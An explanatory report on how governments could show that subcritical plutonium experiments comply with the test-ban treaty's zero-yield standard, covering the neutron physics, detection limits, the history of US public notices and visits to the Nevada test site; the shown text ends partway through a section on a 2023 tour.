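# Transparency for subcritical nuclear experiments: public notices, test-site visits and reciprocal measurement

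## What a subcritical experiment is and why outsiders cannot recognise one

In a subcritical experiment, chemical explosives shock a piece of plutonium, but any nuclear chain reaction in the metal dies out. Weapons laboratories use these experiments to learn how plutonium behaves inside an imploding warhead, and how ageing changes it, now that they no longer explode whole weapons. The United States does this work in tunnels under the Nevada site where it once tested bombs. Russia and China appear to do similar work at their own test sites.

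The US government regards the experiments as legal under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), the 1996 agreement that bans all nuclear explosions. But a very small banned test would use the same metal, explosives and sort of tunnel. Officials and physicists have therefore looked for ways a country could show rivals that its experiments are what it says they are, such as announcing them, letting visitors in and letting the other side measure the radiation. How much these measures can prove depends on the difference between the legal experiment and the illegal one, which lies in how neutrons multiply over roughly a millionth of a second.

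### Chain reactions, growth rates and yield

When a plutonium-239 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it can split, or fission. Each fission releases energy and about three new neutrons (Jones and von Hippel, 1997, *Transparency Measures for Subcritical Experiments Under the CTBT*). Some of these neutrons split more nuclei, and the rest escape through the surface or are lost to other reactions.

The multiplication factor $k$ is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in the current one. When $k$ is below 1, the material is subcritical, so each generation is smaller than the last and the chain reaction dies out. When $k$ is exactly 1, the neutron population holds steady, as in a power reactor. When $k$ is above 1, the material is supercritical, and fission grows exponentially.

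The same lump of plutonium can be subcritical or supercritical, depending on its density. In *CTBT Technical Issues Handbook*, a primer from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory for the treaty negotiations, Carrigan, Harben and colleagues explain this by leakage. Fission produces neutrons throughout the volume of the metal, but they leave through its surface, so a larger lump loses a smaller share of them. Compression has a similar effect, because a denser ball has less surface for the same mass. In an implosion bomb, explosives squeeze a subcritical ball or shell until it becomes supercritical. In a subcritical experiment, $k$ also rises as the explosives compress the plutonium, but it peaks below 1 and falls again as the metal flies apart.

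For events this fast, physicists often prefer a growth rate, $\alpha$, which counts in time instead of generations. De Troullioud de Lanversin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy*, define it by

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = \alpha(t)\,N(t),$$

where $N$ is the number of neutrons at time $t$. Negative $\alpha$ means subcritical, positive $\alpha$ supercritical. To a good approximation $\alpha = (k-1)/\tau$, with $\tau$ the time from one generation to the next. Jones and von Hippel take that time to be about 10 nanoseconds, so a microsecond has room for about 100 generations.

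The fission yield is the energy from all the fissions added together, usually given as the mass of TNT that would release as much:

$$Y = E_f F_0 \int_0^T \exp\!\left(\int_0^t \alpha(t')\,dt'\right) dt$$

Here $E_f$ is the energy per fission, $F_0$ the fission rate at the start, and $T$ the time by which the assembly has expanded so far that the reaction has effectively stopped. (De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues call the starting value a number of fissions; the units need a rate.)

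In a real experiment $\alpha$ changes from moment to moment, and weapons laboratories rarely publish its course. An artificial case with constant $\alpha$ shows how strongly the yield depends on its sign. If $\alpha$ is −10 per microsecond for one microsecond, the integral is $(1-e^{-10})/10$, or about 0.1 microseconds. If it is +10 for the same time, the integral is $(e^{10}-1)/10$, or about 2,200 microseconds. With a generation time of 10 nanoseconds, the two assemblies have $k$ values of only 0.9 and 1.1, but if they start with the same fission rate, their yields differ by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000. A second microsecond would multiply the larger yield by about 22,000 again and add almost nothing to the smaller one.

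This steepness makes it hard to run a very small supercritical test. Such a test is called hydronuclear, and in the treaty talks the United States defined it as one yielding less than 4 pounds (1.8 kg) of TNT equivalent. Jones and von Hippel point out that a small design error can make the yield of a hydronuclear test much larger than intended, which is one reason to do it deep underground.

Yield usually distinguishes a subcritical experiment from a supercritical one, but it is a poor guide near the threshold. Jones and von Hippel calculate that a pure fission experiment that stays subcritical throughout should release no more than a tenth of a microgram of TNT equivalent, even with a commercial neutron source pointed at it. However, an assembly that exceeds $k = 1$ for a few nanoseconds is supercritical but releases hardly more energy than one that stops just short. Because the yield also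 scales with $F_0$, a subcritical assembly under a very intense burst of neutrons can even release more energy than a barely supercritical one that starts from a few stray fissions. This matters because, under the reading of the treaty that the United States proposed, the legal limit depends on the sign of $\alpha$ rather than the amount of energy released.

### What the treaty bans

Article I of the CTBT prohibits each party from carrying out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion or zero yield.

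The sentence came from a draft that Australia tabled in March 1995. *Unfinished Business*, a history of the negotiations from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes how the nuclear powers came to accept it. They had been arguing about which small tests to keep, with the Pentagon pressing for a threshold of 500 tons. Then France announced that it would resume testing in the Pacific, and protests and wine boycotts followed in several countries. On 10 August 1995 the French ambassador endorsed the Australian text, which a French spokesman had already confirmed meant "zero". The next day President Clinton committed the United States to "a true zero yield ban". Britain followed in September, and China by the end of March 1996. Russia, which UNIDIR describes as furious about the decision, did not formally accept it until May.

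The meaning of "zero yield" was less clear. The yield cannot literally be zero, since a kilogram of weapon-grade plutonium on a shelf undergoes about 28,000 spontaneous fissions every second, by Jones and von Hippel's figures. According to de Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues, US negotiators made this point in the talks and proposed that zero yield should mean no self-sustaining fission chain reaction. This definition, the zero-yield standard, leaves subcritical experiments legal whatever their yield.

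Other governments had used broader wording. Britain's ambassador said the treaty should permit no test explosion involving "any release of nuclear energy, no matter how small". In June 1995 India had proposed banning any release of nuclear energy that results from compressing fissile material with chemical explosives. Read literally, this would have outlawed subcritical experiments. No Western delegation took up India's text, and China withdrew the phrase "release of nuclear energy" from its draft after the Australian wording prevailed. According to UNIDIR, the negotiators continued to resist defining a nuclear explosion and settled for what appeared to be a common understanding.

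The zero-yield standard therefore comes from what governments have said about the treaty, not from its text. The Congressional Research Service (2024) writes that the CTBT "contains" a zero-yield standard, but the definition it quotes, a ban on any test producing a "self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction of any kind", comes from a 2019 US State Department report. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) holds that all five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty understand the ban in terms of a self-sustaining chain reaction. De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues write, a little more cautiously, that the other nuclear-armed states have "largely" followed the American reading and that nobody has formally codified it. Even specialists disagree about what is allowed. In *False and Misleading Claims about Verification during the Senate Debate*,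 the seismologist Lynn Sykes (2000) called subcritical experiments legal if they release no nuclear energy, a condition that no plutonium experiment can strictly meet.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) is not in force. It has 188 signatories and 179 ratifications, according to *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation*, published by the CTBTO, the Vienna body that prepares for the treaty's entry into force. The treaty needs ratification by 44 named states to take effect, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither, as The Korea Times reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The ninth state is Russia, which ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted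 to "mirror" the American position, but remains a signatory.

The most important consequence for verification is that nobody can demand an on-site inspection, because the treaty allows them only after it enters into force. Until then, the CTBTO has the International Monitoring System (IMS), a worldwide network of seismic, underwater-sound, infrasound and radioactivity stations that already operates provisionally.

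### The laboratories under Nevada and Novaya Zemlya

The American experiments take place at PULSE, the Principal Underground Laboratory for Subcritical Experimentation, and its history gives outsiders no reason to be less suspicious. *Answers from underground* (Gibson 2025), an article in Los Alamos National Laboratory's magazine, traces the site to 1968, when drillers sank two shafts for a nuclear test that never took place. Twenty years later miners added a horizontal tunnel for another test, Ledoux, a full-scale nuclear explosion in 1990. Jones and von Hippel knew the complex as LYNER, for Low-Yield Nuclear Experimental Research, although its official name was by then U1a. They state that its designers meant it for hydronuclear tests, which the treaty bans.

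Kimball (2024), in *A Former Nuclear Test Site's New Role*, puts the laboratory about 960 feet (just under 300 metres) below the surface. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, went down with a group of outside experts in November 2023. By then the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is in charge of US warheads, had conducted 33 subcritical experiments there. The early ones used alcoves in the tunnel walls, which crews then filled with grout, or holes in the tunnel floor. More recent ones take place inside a steel containment vessel in a reusable chamber called the "zero room". After each experiment, crews move the vessel to the end of a tunnel and seal it in with the debris.

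Since 2003 the main instrument has been Cygnus, a pair of X-ray machines that take two pictures of the plutonium while it is under shock. Two more machines, Scorpius and ZEUS, will join it. Scorpius, an electron accelerator about 400 feet long, will fire four pulses to make a series of images of the last part of an implosion, and Los Alamos expects it to work in the early 2030s. ZEUS will use a strong electric current to compress a plasma of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, so that it gives off a short burst of neutrons at the moment explosives compress the plutonium. The neutrons will cause fissions, the fissions will emit gamma rays, and a detector will record how quickly the gamma rays fade. NNSS, the Nevada site's own organisation, describes this as measuring the decay of fission chains. That decay rate is $\alpha$, the quantity on which the zero-yield standard depends.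 For ZEUS shots, the experimenters will therefore have a direct measurement of $\alpha$ that outsiders cannot access.

There is much less evidence about the Russian side. Lewis, in *U.S.-Russia Test Site Transparency Measures*, relies on official statements and commercial satellite images. In 2012 Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, announced that it would resume subcritical experiments at Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic archipelago where the Soviet Union conducted its last nuclear test in 1990. Satellite images taken some months later showed construction there, with four new buildings and a new tunnel complex at an entrance labelled A-8. Lewis thinks this may be a dedicated laboratory similar in size and purpose to the one in Nevada, and estimates the pace at about five experiments a year. Both are inferences, because satellite images can show that a tunnel was dug but reveal little about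 what happens inside it.

### What satellites, seismometers and radiation detectors miss

Satellite images don't help on the day of a shot either. Jones and von Hippel judged that, from space, the activity around an underground subcritical experiment would be virtually indistinguishable from preparations for a hydronuclear test, and Lewis calls the preparations for the two identical. Tunnels add to the difficulty because most of the equipment and people can stay underground, where, as Carrigan and colleagues note, satellites have trouble following the work.

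Seismic stations measure the total size of a blast. According to de Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues, the IMS can detect nuclear explosions above about 100 tons of TNT anywhere in the world, and much smaller ones in some regions. Novaya Zemlya is among the most closely monitored places on Earth. Sykes reports that on one day in September 1999 the Norwegian network would have detected an event of magnitude 1.84 there, equivalent to about one ton of TNT packed tightly into rock, or perhaps 15 tons in a large cavity that muffles the shock. Even the one-ton threshold is more than 500 times too high to detect a test of 1.8 kg.

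Better seismometers would not solve the problem, because the chemical explosive shakes the ground too. In Jones and von Hippel's model experiment, 25 kg of high explosive surrounds the plutonium. The largest hydronuclear yield under the American definition would make that blast about 7 percent larger, and an outsider who does not know the size of the charge cannot subtract its effect. The same difficulty arises with larger blasts. When the NNSA set off 16 metric tons of chemical explosive in a Nevada tunnel in October 2023, IMS stations recorded a small man-made explosion. Kimball comments that data from stations outside the site are not enough on their own to determine with high confidence whether a blast that small is nuclear. On 30 September 2026 the NNSA (2026) fired another buried chemical charge in Nevada to improve its detection of low-yield nuclear explosions.

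Radiation is the remaining signal, and it would show whether an experiment had gone critical if any reached the surface. Rock weakens neutrons and gamma rays of typical energy by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) for about every 10 cm they travel. Jones and von Hippel apply this to 300 metres of rock, which is 3,000 such lengths and reduces the radiation by a factor of around $10^{1300}$. A hydronuclear test at the 1.8 kg limit emits only about $3 \times 10^{17}$ neutrons, so none reach the surface. Radioactive gas can escape through cracks in the rock, and some IMS stations monitor for it, but a steel vessel can completely contain a test of this size.

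Experts disagree about whether the blind spot matters. Sykes argued that Russia could learn nothing from an explosion of 1 to 15 tons that it could not also learn from a permitted subcritical experiment. Paul Robinson, then director of Sandia National Laboratories, told the US Senate in 1999 that the United States would be at an "intolerable disadvantage" if it kept to zero yield while others experimented up to the limit of detection. Sykes has the better evidence on the value of tiny tests to a weapons programme. But the treaty bans even explosions with no military value, and a government that suspects cheating is unlikely to drop the accusation because the test was of no use.

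Two episodes from the 1990s show how such suspicions start. On 13 January 1996 a seismic array in Norway recorded a magnitude 2.5 event near Novaya Zemlya, where US intelligence had noticed activity that month. An explosion of that magnitude would have had a yield of a few tons of TNT, or perhaps a thousand tons if a cavity had muffled it. In leaks to the *Washington Times*, an unnamed official said that many at the Pentagon had few doubts Moscow had set off a small nuclear weapon. The State Department said publicly that Russia was keeping to its moratorium. A consortium of research seismologists later found that the event was an earthquake under the sea, not at the test site.

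The second case, which Sykes has reconstructed, went further. Russia conducted a subcritical experiment at Novaya Zemlya on 14 August 1997, and the United States saw the activity. Two days later a small earthquake occurred beneath the Kara Sea. The first US estimate of its location used data from only two stations, both in southern Scandinavia, and someone entered the coordinates of an old nuclear test as the position of the event. On 18 August the CIA issued a high-priority alert that Russia had probably conducted a nuclear test. The State Department summoned the Russian ambassador, and the senior American diplomat in Moscow delivered a protest at the Foreign Ministry. Yet the IMS data centre had placed the event well offshore within hours, and within weeks seismologists in four countries, including the United States, had identified it as an earthquake. In November the CIA conceded that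 the event was not nuclear and almost certainly had nothing to do with the test site, but would not say that it was an earthquake.

The seismologists were right, and their evidence was good enough to settle the question of the 16 August event. It was far less useful for judging the experiment of 14 August. No station had detected seismic waves from the test site that day, which limited how large the blast could have been but did not show whether the plutonium had gone supercritical for an instant.

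## Public notices of US experiments since 1997

The easiest way for a government to prevent suspicion about a subcritical experiment is to announce it. A notice requires no agreement with a rival and reveals only what the government chooses. The United States has published notices since its programme began, but it no longer issues them in advance, and they now contain much less information.

### From the first announcement to Unicorn

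The Department of Energy, which owns the weapons laboratories, announced the programme on 27 October 1995, eleven weeks after President Clinton committed the country to zero yield. It planned six experiments for 1996 and 1997. According to Greenpeace (1995), the first, Rebound, was due on 18 June 1996. The department presented the plan as support for a zero-yield ban, but Greenpeace thought the experiments would most likely be hydronuclear. WISE, an anti-nuclear information service in Amsterdam, agreed, and added that a zero-yield treaty would allow such tests as long as the nuclear yield stayed below that of the chemical explosive. That misread the American position, since the zero-yield standard bans hydronuclear tests of any size.

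Rebound was delayed by a year. Arms Control Today's *DOE Sets First 'Subcritical' Test for June* reports that the department postponed it at the last minute in June 1996, during the final stages of the treaty talks, and cited environmental review. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary approved the experiments again in December. The Las Vegas Sun reported at the time that officials were discussing whether to share information from them with other countries.

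In *Statement of the Secretary of Energy Federico Pena on the Schedule* (1997), O'Leary's successor, Pena, set the first experiment for June 1997 and listed the department's transparency measures. Experts at Los Alamos and Livermore would review every design. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence, had reviewed the first two designs and found "no conceivable scenario" in which they would lead to criticality. JASON would also review the results, and later experiments would get a similar independent review. The stated purpose of these measures was to assure the public, and they gave foreign governments only documents to read. The department also explained that the experiments would keep the site ready for nuclear testing because they exercised many of the same operations.

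The early notices were specific. The release of 2 July 1997 on Rebound, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Department of Energy Subcritical Tests* (1997), describes three assemblies containing about 75 kg of explosive in total. They shocked about two dozen pieces of plutonium, which weighed less than 1.5 kg in total and at most 70 grams each. The Department of Energy's *Second Subcritical Experiment Scheduled for September 18* (1997) gave the date of the second experiment, Holog, two days ahead. It also gave the masses of the two plutonium samples (77 and 50 grams) and of the explosive behind each (50 grams).

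A physicist can do something with such numbers. A bare sphere of plutonium at normal density needs a mass of roughly 10 kg to become critical, and the critical mass $M_c$ falls with the square of the density $\rho$:

$$M_c \propto \frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

A 70-gram piece would therefore have to reach about $\sqrt{10{,}000/70} \approx 12$ times its normal density, far more than chemical explosives can achieve. Material that reflects neutrons back into the metal lowers the figure, but not by enough to matter here. The size of the largest piece is more reassuring than the total, because 1.5 kg in a single ball would need to reach only about 2.6 times normal density. Readers could therefore work out for themselves that Rebound had been subcritical, but only if they trusted the department's figures.

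By 2006 the notices no longer gave masses, but they still gave dates in advance. NNSA's *Krakatau Subcritical Experiment Scheduled* (2006) gave two days' warning of an experiment the agency was conducting with Britain. NNSA's *Unicorn Subcritical Experiment Scheduled* (2006) also gave two days' warning that August, and a second release on the day of the experiment, NNSA's *Unicorn Subcritical Experiment Conducted at NTS* (2006), confirmed that it had taken place.

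NNSA had also announced Unicorn much earlier, in *“Unicorn” Subcritical Experiment Planned* (2003). The agency intended to fire this experiment in a vertical hole instead of the usual tunnels. As quoted in NNBW's *Scientists plan 2004 nuclear experiment at Nevada Test Site*, it warned that the preparations would "appear visually similar" to those for the nuclear tests it had conducted before 1992. The 2003 notice was probably more useful to a foreign government than any other in the series, because it gave analysts in Moscow or Beijing an explanation for the preparations before they saw them in satellite pictures.

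### When advance notice stopped

The table covers the first two experiments, the last two before the practice changed, and every later one with a public date. The numbers in brackets follow the official count at the time of each announcement.

| Experiment | Fired | First public notice | Before or after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebound (1st) | 2 July 1997 | Earlier in 1997, for June | Before, month only |
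| Holog (2nd) | 18 September 1997 | 16 September 1997 | Before, by 2 days |
| Krakatau (22nd) | 23 February 2006 | 21 February 2006 | Before, by 2 days |
| Unicorn (23rd) | 30 August 2006 | 22 August 2003 (plan); 28 August 2006 (date) | Before, by 2 days for the date |
| Bacchus (24th) | 15 September 2010 | 12 October 2010 | After, by 27 days |
| 25th | December 2010 | Mid-June 2011 | After, by about 6 months |
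| 26th | February 2011 | Mid-June 2011 | After, by about 4 months |
| Pollux (27th) | 5 December 2012 | 6 December 2012 | After, by 1 day |
| 28th | 13 December 2017 | October 2018 | After, by about 10 months |
| Ediza (29th) | 13 February 2019 | 24 May 2019 | After, by 100 days |
| Nightshade A (30th) | November 2020 | By 20 January 2021 | After, by weeks |
| Nightshade B (31st) | 22 June 2021 | 5 August 2021 (trade press); April 2022 (general press) | After, by 6 weeks or 10 months |
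| Nightshade C (32nd) | 16 September 2021 | April 2022 | After, by about 7 months |
| First of the Nimble series (34th) | 14 May 2024 | 16 May 2024 | After, by 2 days |

The NNSA stopped giving advance notice with Bacchus, the first experiment after a four-year pause. Kanazaki (2010), in *U.S. conducts subcritical nuclear test*, reported that the experiment became public on 12 October. Jim Haber of the Nevada Desert Experience, a local anti-nuclear group, told Kanazaki that the NNSA usually gave 48 hours' warning and this time had not. An official responsible for the site had told a Hiroshima newspaper in November 2009 that three experiments would take place by the following September, so outsiders knew of the plan but not the date. The activist Kishner, in *NNSA Keeps Conducting 'Nuclear Tests' and Mentioning Them Well After the Fact*, writes that the agency dropped its notice policy without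 telling anyone. The agency does not seem to have explained the change since.

From then on, news of experiments came out in no consistent way. Kishner found that the world learned of the next two from a small chart in a PDF. NNSA (2012) announced Pollux the day after firing it. *Trump administration turns its back on global public opinion* (Akechi and Kanazaki, 2018) reports that the December 2017 experiment became known ten months later, when a news agency noticed it in one of the NNSA's quarterly reports. The City of Hiroshima's *Protest letter against the US nuclear test* (2018) gives the firing date.

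Livermore announced Ediza on 24 May 2019, according to Niiyama and Akechi's *A-bomb survivors express anger and concern over U.S. attitude toward nuclear disarmament* (2019). Two weeks earlier, the trade publication Exchange Monitor had already reported in *NNSA Subcritical Plutonium Test Data and Schedule Unaffected by Rad Leak* (2019) that a recent experiment, presumably Ediza, had breached its steel container, which had never happened before.

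The Nightshade series followed the same pattern. Newser reported that a laboratory document disclosed the first shot without giving the day. Exchange Monitor's *Samples Shipped for LANL’s Next Subcritical Plutonium Test at Nevada* (2021) informed specialists that the second shot had been fired in June and that the third was due by September. The general public found out the following April. A clock in Hiroshima's peace museum counts the days since the last nuclear test, and The Japan Times (2022) reported that the museum had to turn it back from 499 days to 209.

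Of the ten experiments in the table that took place after 2006, the NNSA announced only two within two days. Those it announced later took place under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden, so the delays were not limited to one administration.

If a government announces the date of an experiment in advance, other governments can watch the site at the stated time, and activity on any other day needs its own explanation. A government that announces afterwards could wait to see what others had noticed and admit only to that. Nothing suggests that the United States has done this, but a suspicious observer cannot rule it out. In a 2012 letter to President Obama that Kishner quotes, Hiroshima's mayor, Matsui Kazumi, objected that Washington had revealed its experiments only months later and that this had "aroused suspicion regarding your intentions".

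### The count of experiments

The table skips from the 32nd experiment to the 34th. In June 2023 the NNSA's administrator gave the total as 33, although the agency had disclosed no new shot. Nordot, a Japanese news platform, reported that Peace Depot, a research institute in Yokohama, obtained the explanation in March 2024 through a freedom-of-information request. The agency had broadened its criteria and added Thermos, a series of plutonium experiments from February to May 2007, to the count as a single item. It had previously left Thermos out partly because those shots used less plutonium and explosives than the others.

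Even a correct count is therefore hard to verify without knowing how it defines a subcritical experiment. If Russian intelligence had learned of Thermos in 2007 and checked the American list, it would have found no matching entry, even though Thermos used explosives to shock plutonium under Nevada. The NNSA also does not list plutonium shots on Sandia's Z Machine, which uses large electrical pulses to study materials, as subcritical experiments. Kishner counted six of these shots between 2010 and the autumn of 2012. The Hiroshima museum does reset its clock for them.

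### What the notice of May 2024 contains

In its most recent notice, which is short, NNSA (2024) reported that Livermore led the experiment at the PULSE laboratory on the evening of 14 May, and that it was the first in the Nimble series. The agency said that the experiment "performed as predicted" and "did not form a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction", and that all 34 experiments had met the zero-yield standard. It also repeated a plan to run such experiments more often and said it had no technical need to resume nuclear testing.

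This wording is better on the legal point than that of 1997, when the department wrote that "no nuclear chain reaction occurred" in Rebound. That claim is too strong, since short chains of fissions occur in any piece of plutonium. But the 2024 notice doesn't name the experiment, describe the assembly, mention an outside reviewer, or give the plutonium mass, explosive mass or any radiation reading. According to Defense Daily's *Livermore Fires Underground Subcritical Nuclear Experiment at Nevada Site*, a Livermore official had said in 2023 that the first Nimble shot was called Nob Hill. Exchange Monitor reported that officials at the Nevada site later gave that name to the next shot.

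A plausible reason for leaving out the masses is that some later experiments were closer to a real weapon. Rebound and Holog used small separate pieces of metal, whereas these later experiments imploded scale models of a warhead's first stage. A half-scale model needs one-eighth of the plutonium in a full-size one, and Kishner, drawing on the nuclear analyst Hans Kristensen, reports that the NNSA hoped eventually to reach a scale of 0.7, which would take about a third. Gibson describes the work at PULSE as using plutonium in "weapons-relevant quantities". A foreign weapons designer could learn more from the mass used in such an experiment than from Rebound's figures. Publishing it would also be less reassuring, because a third of a warhead's plutonium inside an implosion is much closer to critical than a 70-gram piece.

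A reader can check rather little of the notice:

- **Time and place.** Satellites may show activity around the shafts, and seismic stations would have caught a large explosion that evening. Neither would confirm that a small charge went off when the NNSA said it did.
- **The count.** Anyone can compare it with earlier notices and, as Peace Depot did, ask about discrepancies.
- **"Performed as predicted".** The NNSA has not published the prediction.
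- **No supercritical chain reaction.** Nobody outside can check this. NNSS later reported that instruments had collected data on more than 200 channels, but neither organisation released readings that would settle the matter.

The US government could have issued the same notice to hide a hydronuclear test. The notice does put the government on record, and Gibson (2025), in *A critical crew*, writes that each experiment involves hundreds of people, any of whom might one day contradict it. That makes lying riskier, but it gives a rival little basis for judging whether the notice is true in the week after an experiment.

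### Plans and silence since 2024

NNSS expects the United States to conduct about three subcritical experiments a year by the end of the decade, up from an average of a little over one a year from 1997 to 2024. Los Alamos has experiments scheduled into 2032. In October 2025, Gibson described a series of five that would begin in early 2026, the first using the Cygnus X-ray machines and the rest using ZEUS.

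The next Nimble shot was due in April 2025. Exchange Monitor's *Trump* (2025) reported that Teresa Robbins, then acting head of the NNSA, did not comment when asked whether it had happened, and that as of November the last publicly known experiment was still that of May 2024. That still appears to be true in early December 2026, with no notice of any experiment in 2025 or 2026. Delays and cancellations are common in this programme, so the shots may have been postponed. But if the April 2025 experiment took place on schedule, the public has already waited twenty months for a notice, twice the longest wait in the table.

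The silence came at a bad time. In the autumn of 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the tests would be "noncritical explosions", but Trump told CBS that other countries were testing and that he did not want the United States to be the only one that didn't. The laboratories have also used imprecise language. In *A critical crew*, Gibson writes that ZEUS will let scientists examine when plutonium "achieves criticality", which a subcritical experiment must never allow. This is almost certainly a slip, since Gibson's companion article explains that ZEUS will measure how close the metal comes to the threshold, but it could mislead foreign analysts, who also read these articles.

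### Advance notice of chemical explosions

The United States has treated its large chemical explosions differently. Hinderstein (2023), in *Remarks by NNSA Deputy Administrator for Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation Corey Hinderstein*, told a CTBTO conference that the NNSA notifies the organisation's secretariat before such blasts in Nevada, so that the secretariat can make sure the relevant stations are running. It had last done so in September 2020. The NNSA also publishes data after the explosions, such as a 2021 release covering experiments from 2018 and 2019. Under the treaty's protocol, notification is voluntary and applies only to chemical explosions of 300 tons or more, and the Nevada charges have been far smaller.

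Such a notice is more useful than one about a subcritical shot because outsiders can check the announced time and size of the blast against their own recordings. Oddly, other countries get the longest warning of the explosions they can observe anyway. This is partly because there is little point in alerting the operators of a distant seismic station to a charge it cannot detect. But a country that sent a date to Vienna would still commit itself, even if no instrument there could be used to check it.

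The NNSA told the CTBTO in advance about its explosion of 18 October 2023, which came at a tense time. On 10 October Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, had suggested that the United States might be making preparations at its test site. Eight days later the NNSA set off its 16-ton chemical charge, along with radioactive tracers, in P-Tunnel in Nevada. Russia's parliament completed its vote to withdraw ratification of the CTBT the same day. Kimball calls this "a coincidence of bad timing".

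Two days after the blast, the deputy speaker of Russia's upper house called for an international assessment of whether it had complied with the treaty. Ryabkov was more careful. He said the blast violated neither the American moratorium nor the treaty if the explosives were chemical, which Moscow was still verifying. That condition was fair, given the limits of seismic data. Although he had voiced suspicion a week earlier, he did not accuse the United States of a violation. The advance notice does not fully explain his response, but it had given Russian officials a specific account to verify.

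The NNSA used P-Tunnel again on 30 September 2026 and announced the blast the same afternoon. It said this experiment was meant to help detect "decoupled" explosions, which are muffled by a large cavity, and that China had conducted a test of this type in June 2020. The release gives no explosive mass and mentions neither a plan to publish the data nor a notification to the CTBTO, though the agency may have informed the CTBTO privately. The release was plainly written to deter rather than reassure, and in it the NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, described the experiment as "sending a clear message" that America would never be outmatched. The next day Trevithick (2026) emphasised the imitation of a nuclear test in the headline *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*.

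### Russian readings, and what Russia and China publish

Ryabkov also responded to the May 2024 subcritical experiment, four days after the notice. According to TASS, the Russian state news agency, he said Russia was watching the Nevada site closely and saw the experiment as a test of "the capability of the US nuclear arsenal". He linked it to signs that the United States was considering new warheads. He said Russia's policy would stay the same as long as the United States refrained from full-scale tests.

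Ryabkov objected to the experiment's purpose and did not dispute that it was subcritical. American sources partly support his objection. In *A critical crew*, the Los Alamos physicist Candace Joggerst, who designs the fission stages of thermonuclear weapons, looks forward to trying out one of her own designs in the experiment planned for early 2026. Better notices, or even perfect measurements, could show that such an experiment was legal, but they would not address a rival's worry that it was useful.

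Russia publishes less. It does not appear to have issued notices of individual shots since Rosatom's 2012 announcement, so Lewis could only estimate their pace.

Outsiders also depend on overhead images to follow activity at Lop Nur, the Chinese test site. In OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace describes images that show larger equipment areas, more housing and at least one new tunnel. The American accusation that China conducted a test in June 2020 shows how little such images settle. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, a US official said the alleged test took place at 09:18 Greenwich time on 22 June, with a magnitude of about 2.75. Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, said that its stations had detected two very small seismic events twelve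 seconds apart. China responded by urging the United States to uphold the moratorium on testing.

Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies then compared satellite pictures of the northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* reports no significant change between them, but notes that a test could have taken place elsewhere on the large site, or in one of those tunnels without leaving a visible mark. China appears to have published no list of experiments at Lop Nur to compare with the two seismic events.

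## Visits and joint measurements at nuclear test sites

Other governments have to take a public notice on trust, but a visit lets them see something for themselves. On a visit, hosts may simply show guests a place, or guests may bring instruments and measure something that happens there. The United States has shown outsiders around its Nevada site several times since 2016. In 1988 it let Soviet scientists measure a nuclear explosion there, and American scientists measured one in Kazakhstan in return. Nobody appears to have measured a rival's subcritical experiment.

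### Guided tours of Nevada

The NNSA has publicised at least four tours for people with a stake in the test ban.

| Date | Guests | What the NNSA showed them in Nevada |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | Diplomats from Argentina, Britain, France, Indonesia, Nigeria, Romania, Slovakia, South Africa, South Korea and Switzerland; the head of the CTBTO; the UN disarmament office | The programme that maintains warheads without testing; technical support for the CTBT |
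| April 2023 | Robert Floyd, by then head of the CTBTO, and two of his staff | Old test areas; the underground laboratory now called PULSE |
| November 2023 | 13 non-governmental experts | Old test areas; P-Tunnel; PULSE |
| July 2024 | Diplomats from Australia, Ghana, Japan, Mexico, Singapore, Sweden and the United Arab Emirates; Floyd again | P-Tunnel; projects from the warhead programme |

In 2016 NNSA officials said they hoped such tours would build international confidence in American commitments. Fifty trainee inspectors from 32 countries had visited the site that May to learn what the traces of old nuclear explosions look like. A photograph in NNSA (2023) shows Floyd's party nearly 1,000 feet underground, listening to a Nevada scientist explain the laboratory. The diplomats who visited in 2024 may not have gone down to PULSE, since NNSA (2024) describes them entering P-Tunnel but mentions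 PULSE only in general terms.

No Russian or Chinese official appears on any of these guest lists, even though Jill Hruby, who then ran the NNSA, acknowledged that a main reason for the new openness was to dispel Russian allegations about preparations for a test. Moscow therefore has only second-hand accounts of the tours. Some of the visitors were credible witnesses, because several of the eleven American and international organisations that sent people in November 2023, according to NNSA (2023), campaign for the test ban and would have had every reason to publicise a violation. But a Russian official who distrusts the NNSA is unlikely to find an American think tank much more convincing.

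The NNSA does not seem to have publicised another such tour since July 2024, and access has become a problem even for Americans. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reports that the chair of a federal safety board complained to Congress about the Nevada site in the summer of 2026. The board could not get unredacted reports from top officials, operational databases or schedules of highly hazardous activities. If the site withholds schedules from a domestic safety body, it is unlikely to show them to foreign visitors.

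### Two hours underground in November 2023

Kimball described the November 2023 tour in enough detail to assess each sight as evidence. How strong the evidence is depends a good deal on which accusation is being considered.

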